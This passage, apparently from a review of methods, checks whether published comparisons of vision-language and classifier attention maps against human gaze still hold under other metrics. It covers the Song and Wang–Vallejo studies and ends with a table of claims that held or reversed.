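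Song and colleagues also conclude that the models predict exploratory viewing better than first glances, because GPT-5.4's Pearson correlation rose from 0.217 after one second to 0.408 after seven. The other models' correlations rose too, except for UI-TARS 1.5, whose highest was at three seconds. The metric alone could produce this pattern. If a model evenly highlights 30% of a screen, and people look only inside that area, covering 5% of the screen after one second and 20% after seven, the correlation rises from 0.35 to 0.76 even though the model's map hasn't changed. Asking a model for 30 to 50 points encourages broad maps, and Song and colleagues suggest that a different number might shift the predictions towards earlier looks. The conclusion could still reverse if someone varied that number or divided each correlation by human agreement at the same duration.

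#### A reversal under KL

*Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* (Wang and Vallejo, 2026) is a smaller study of the same kind, with 33 scenes and ten viewers.

| Model | Pearson | NSS | AUC | KL (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 0.571 | 1.13 | 0.840 | 2.75 |
| GPT-4o | 0.515 | 0.99 | 0.806 | 1.77 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.514 | 1.01 | 0.821 | 2.02 |
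| Claude | 0.425 | 0.83 | 0.779 | 2.35 |

Gemini Pro is best on three metrics and worst on the fourth, KL. Wang and Vallejo take this to mean that it finds the right places but distributes attention among them less like people do. A simpler explanation may be how they handle zeros. Their maps consist of 20 to 25 blurred discs, so areas far from any disc can have a value of exactly zero, which they replace with 10⁻¹⁰. If a map's values average 0.2 before it is divided by its sum, each 1% of human attention that falls on such an area adds about 0.2 to KL, so roughly 5% would account for the entire gap between Gemini Pro and GPT-4o. Repeating the calculation with a larger constant would show whether this happened.

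The study also concludes that GPT-4o's maps fit the human tendency to notice threats. The evidence is a positive NSS, but a centre map would usually have one too. The prompt also told the models to favour the centre slightly and to prioritise hazards, faces and vehicles, so the maps partly reflect the researchers' own description of human attention. Wang and Vallejo say a proper test would need neutral and risky versions of the same scene.

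The Gemini models did poorly on screenshots, but Gemini Pro did well on scenes. This also shows that a ranking on one set of images is a poor guide to the ranking on another, although the model versions may differ.

### Which kinds of claim proved fragile

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| More accurate classifiers match people's clicks less well | Untested under another agreement metric, open to reversal |
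| Explanation maps fall short of radiologists on average | Held |
| They fall short for every finding | Reversed for consolidation |
| MedicalPatchNet localises disease better than Grad-CAM++ | Reversed on films where both highlight a region |
| LSTM decoders match gaze locations better than Transformers | Held |
| CNN encoders match them better than ViT encoders | Reversed for one decoder on one task |
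| Training on human attention moves a transformer's map towards people's | Held |
| GPT-5.4 is closest to seven-second gaze on screenshots | Held |
| Claude Opus 4.6 is second | Reversed |
| Models predict later looks better than first glances | Open to reversal |
| Gemini Pro is closest to gaze in everyday scenes | Reversed |

The claims that held up under other metrics compare two averages that are far apart, and they concern only where people and models look. Claims that rank close competitors or are about every finding were much more fragile. The inference that a model is human-like because it matches the location of people's attention was also much more fragile, because most of the reported metrics don't depend on how concentrated a map is.

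The two reversals among the commercial models are weaker evidence against the published claims than the reversal of the encoder result. Both appeared under KL, which a few zeros can dominate, whereas the encoder result reversed under a correction that removed a known alternative explanation. The reversal for MedicalPatchNet came from the choice of which films to average over, while the IoU formula stayed the same.

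Researchers have also run only some of the possible tests on the claims that held up. None of these studies reports earth mover's distance, and none of the gaze studies reports information gain. The trend across 84 classifiers covers more models than any other claim here, but the heatmap comparisons behind it have used only one agreement metric.
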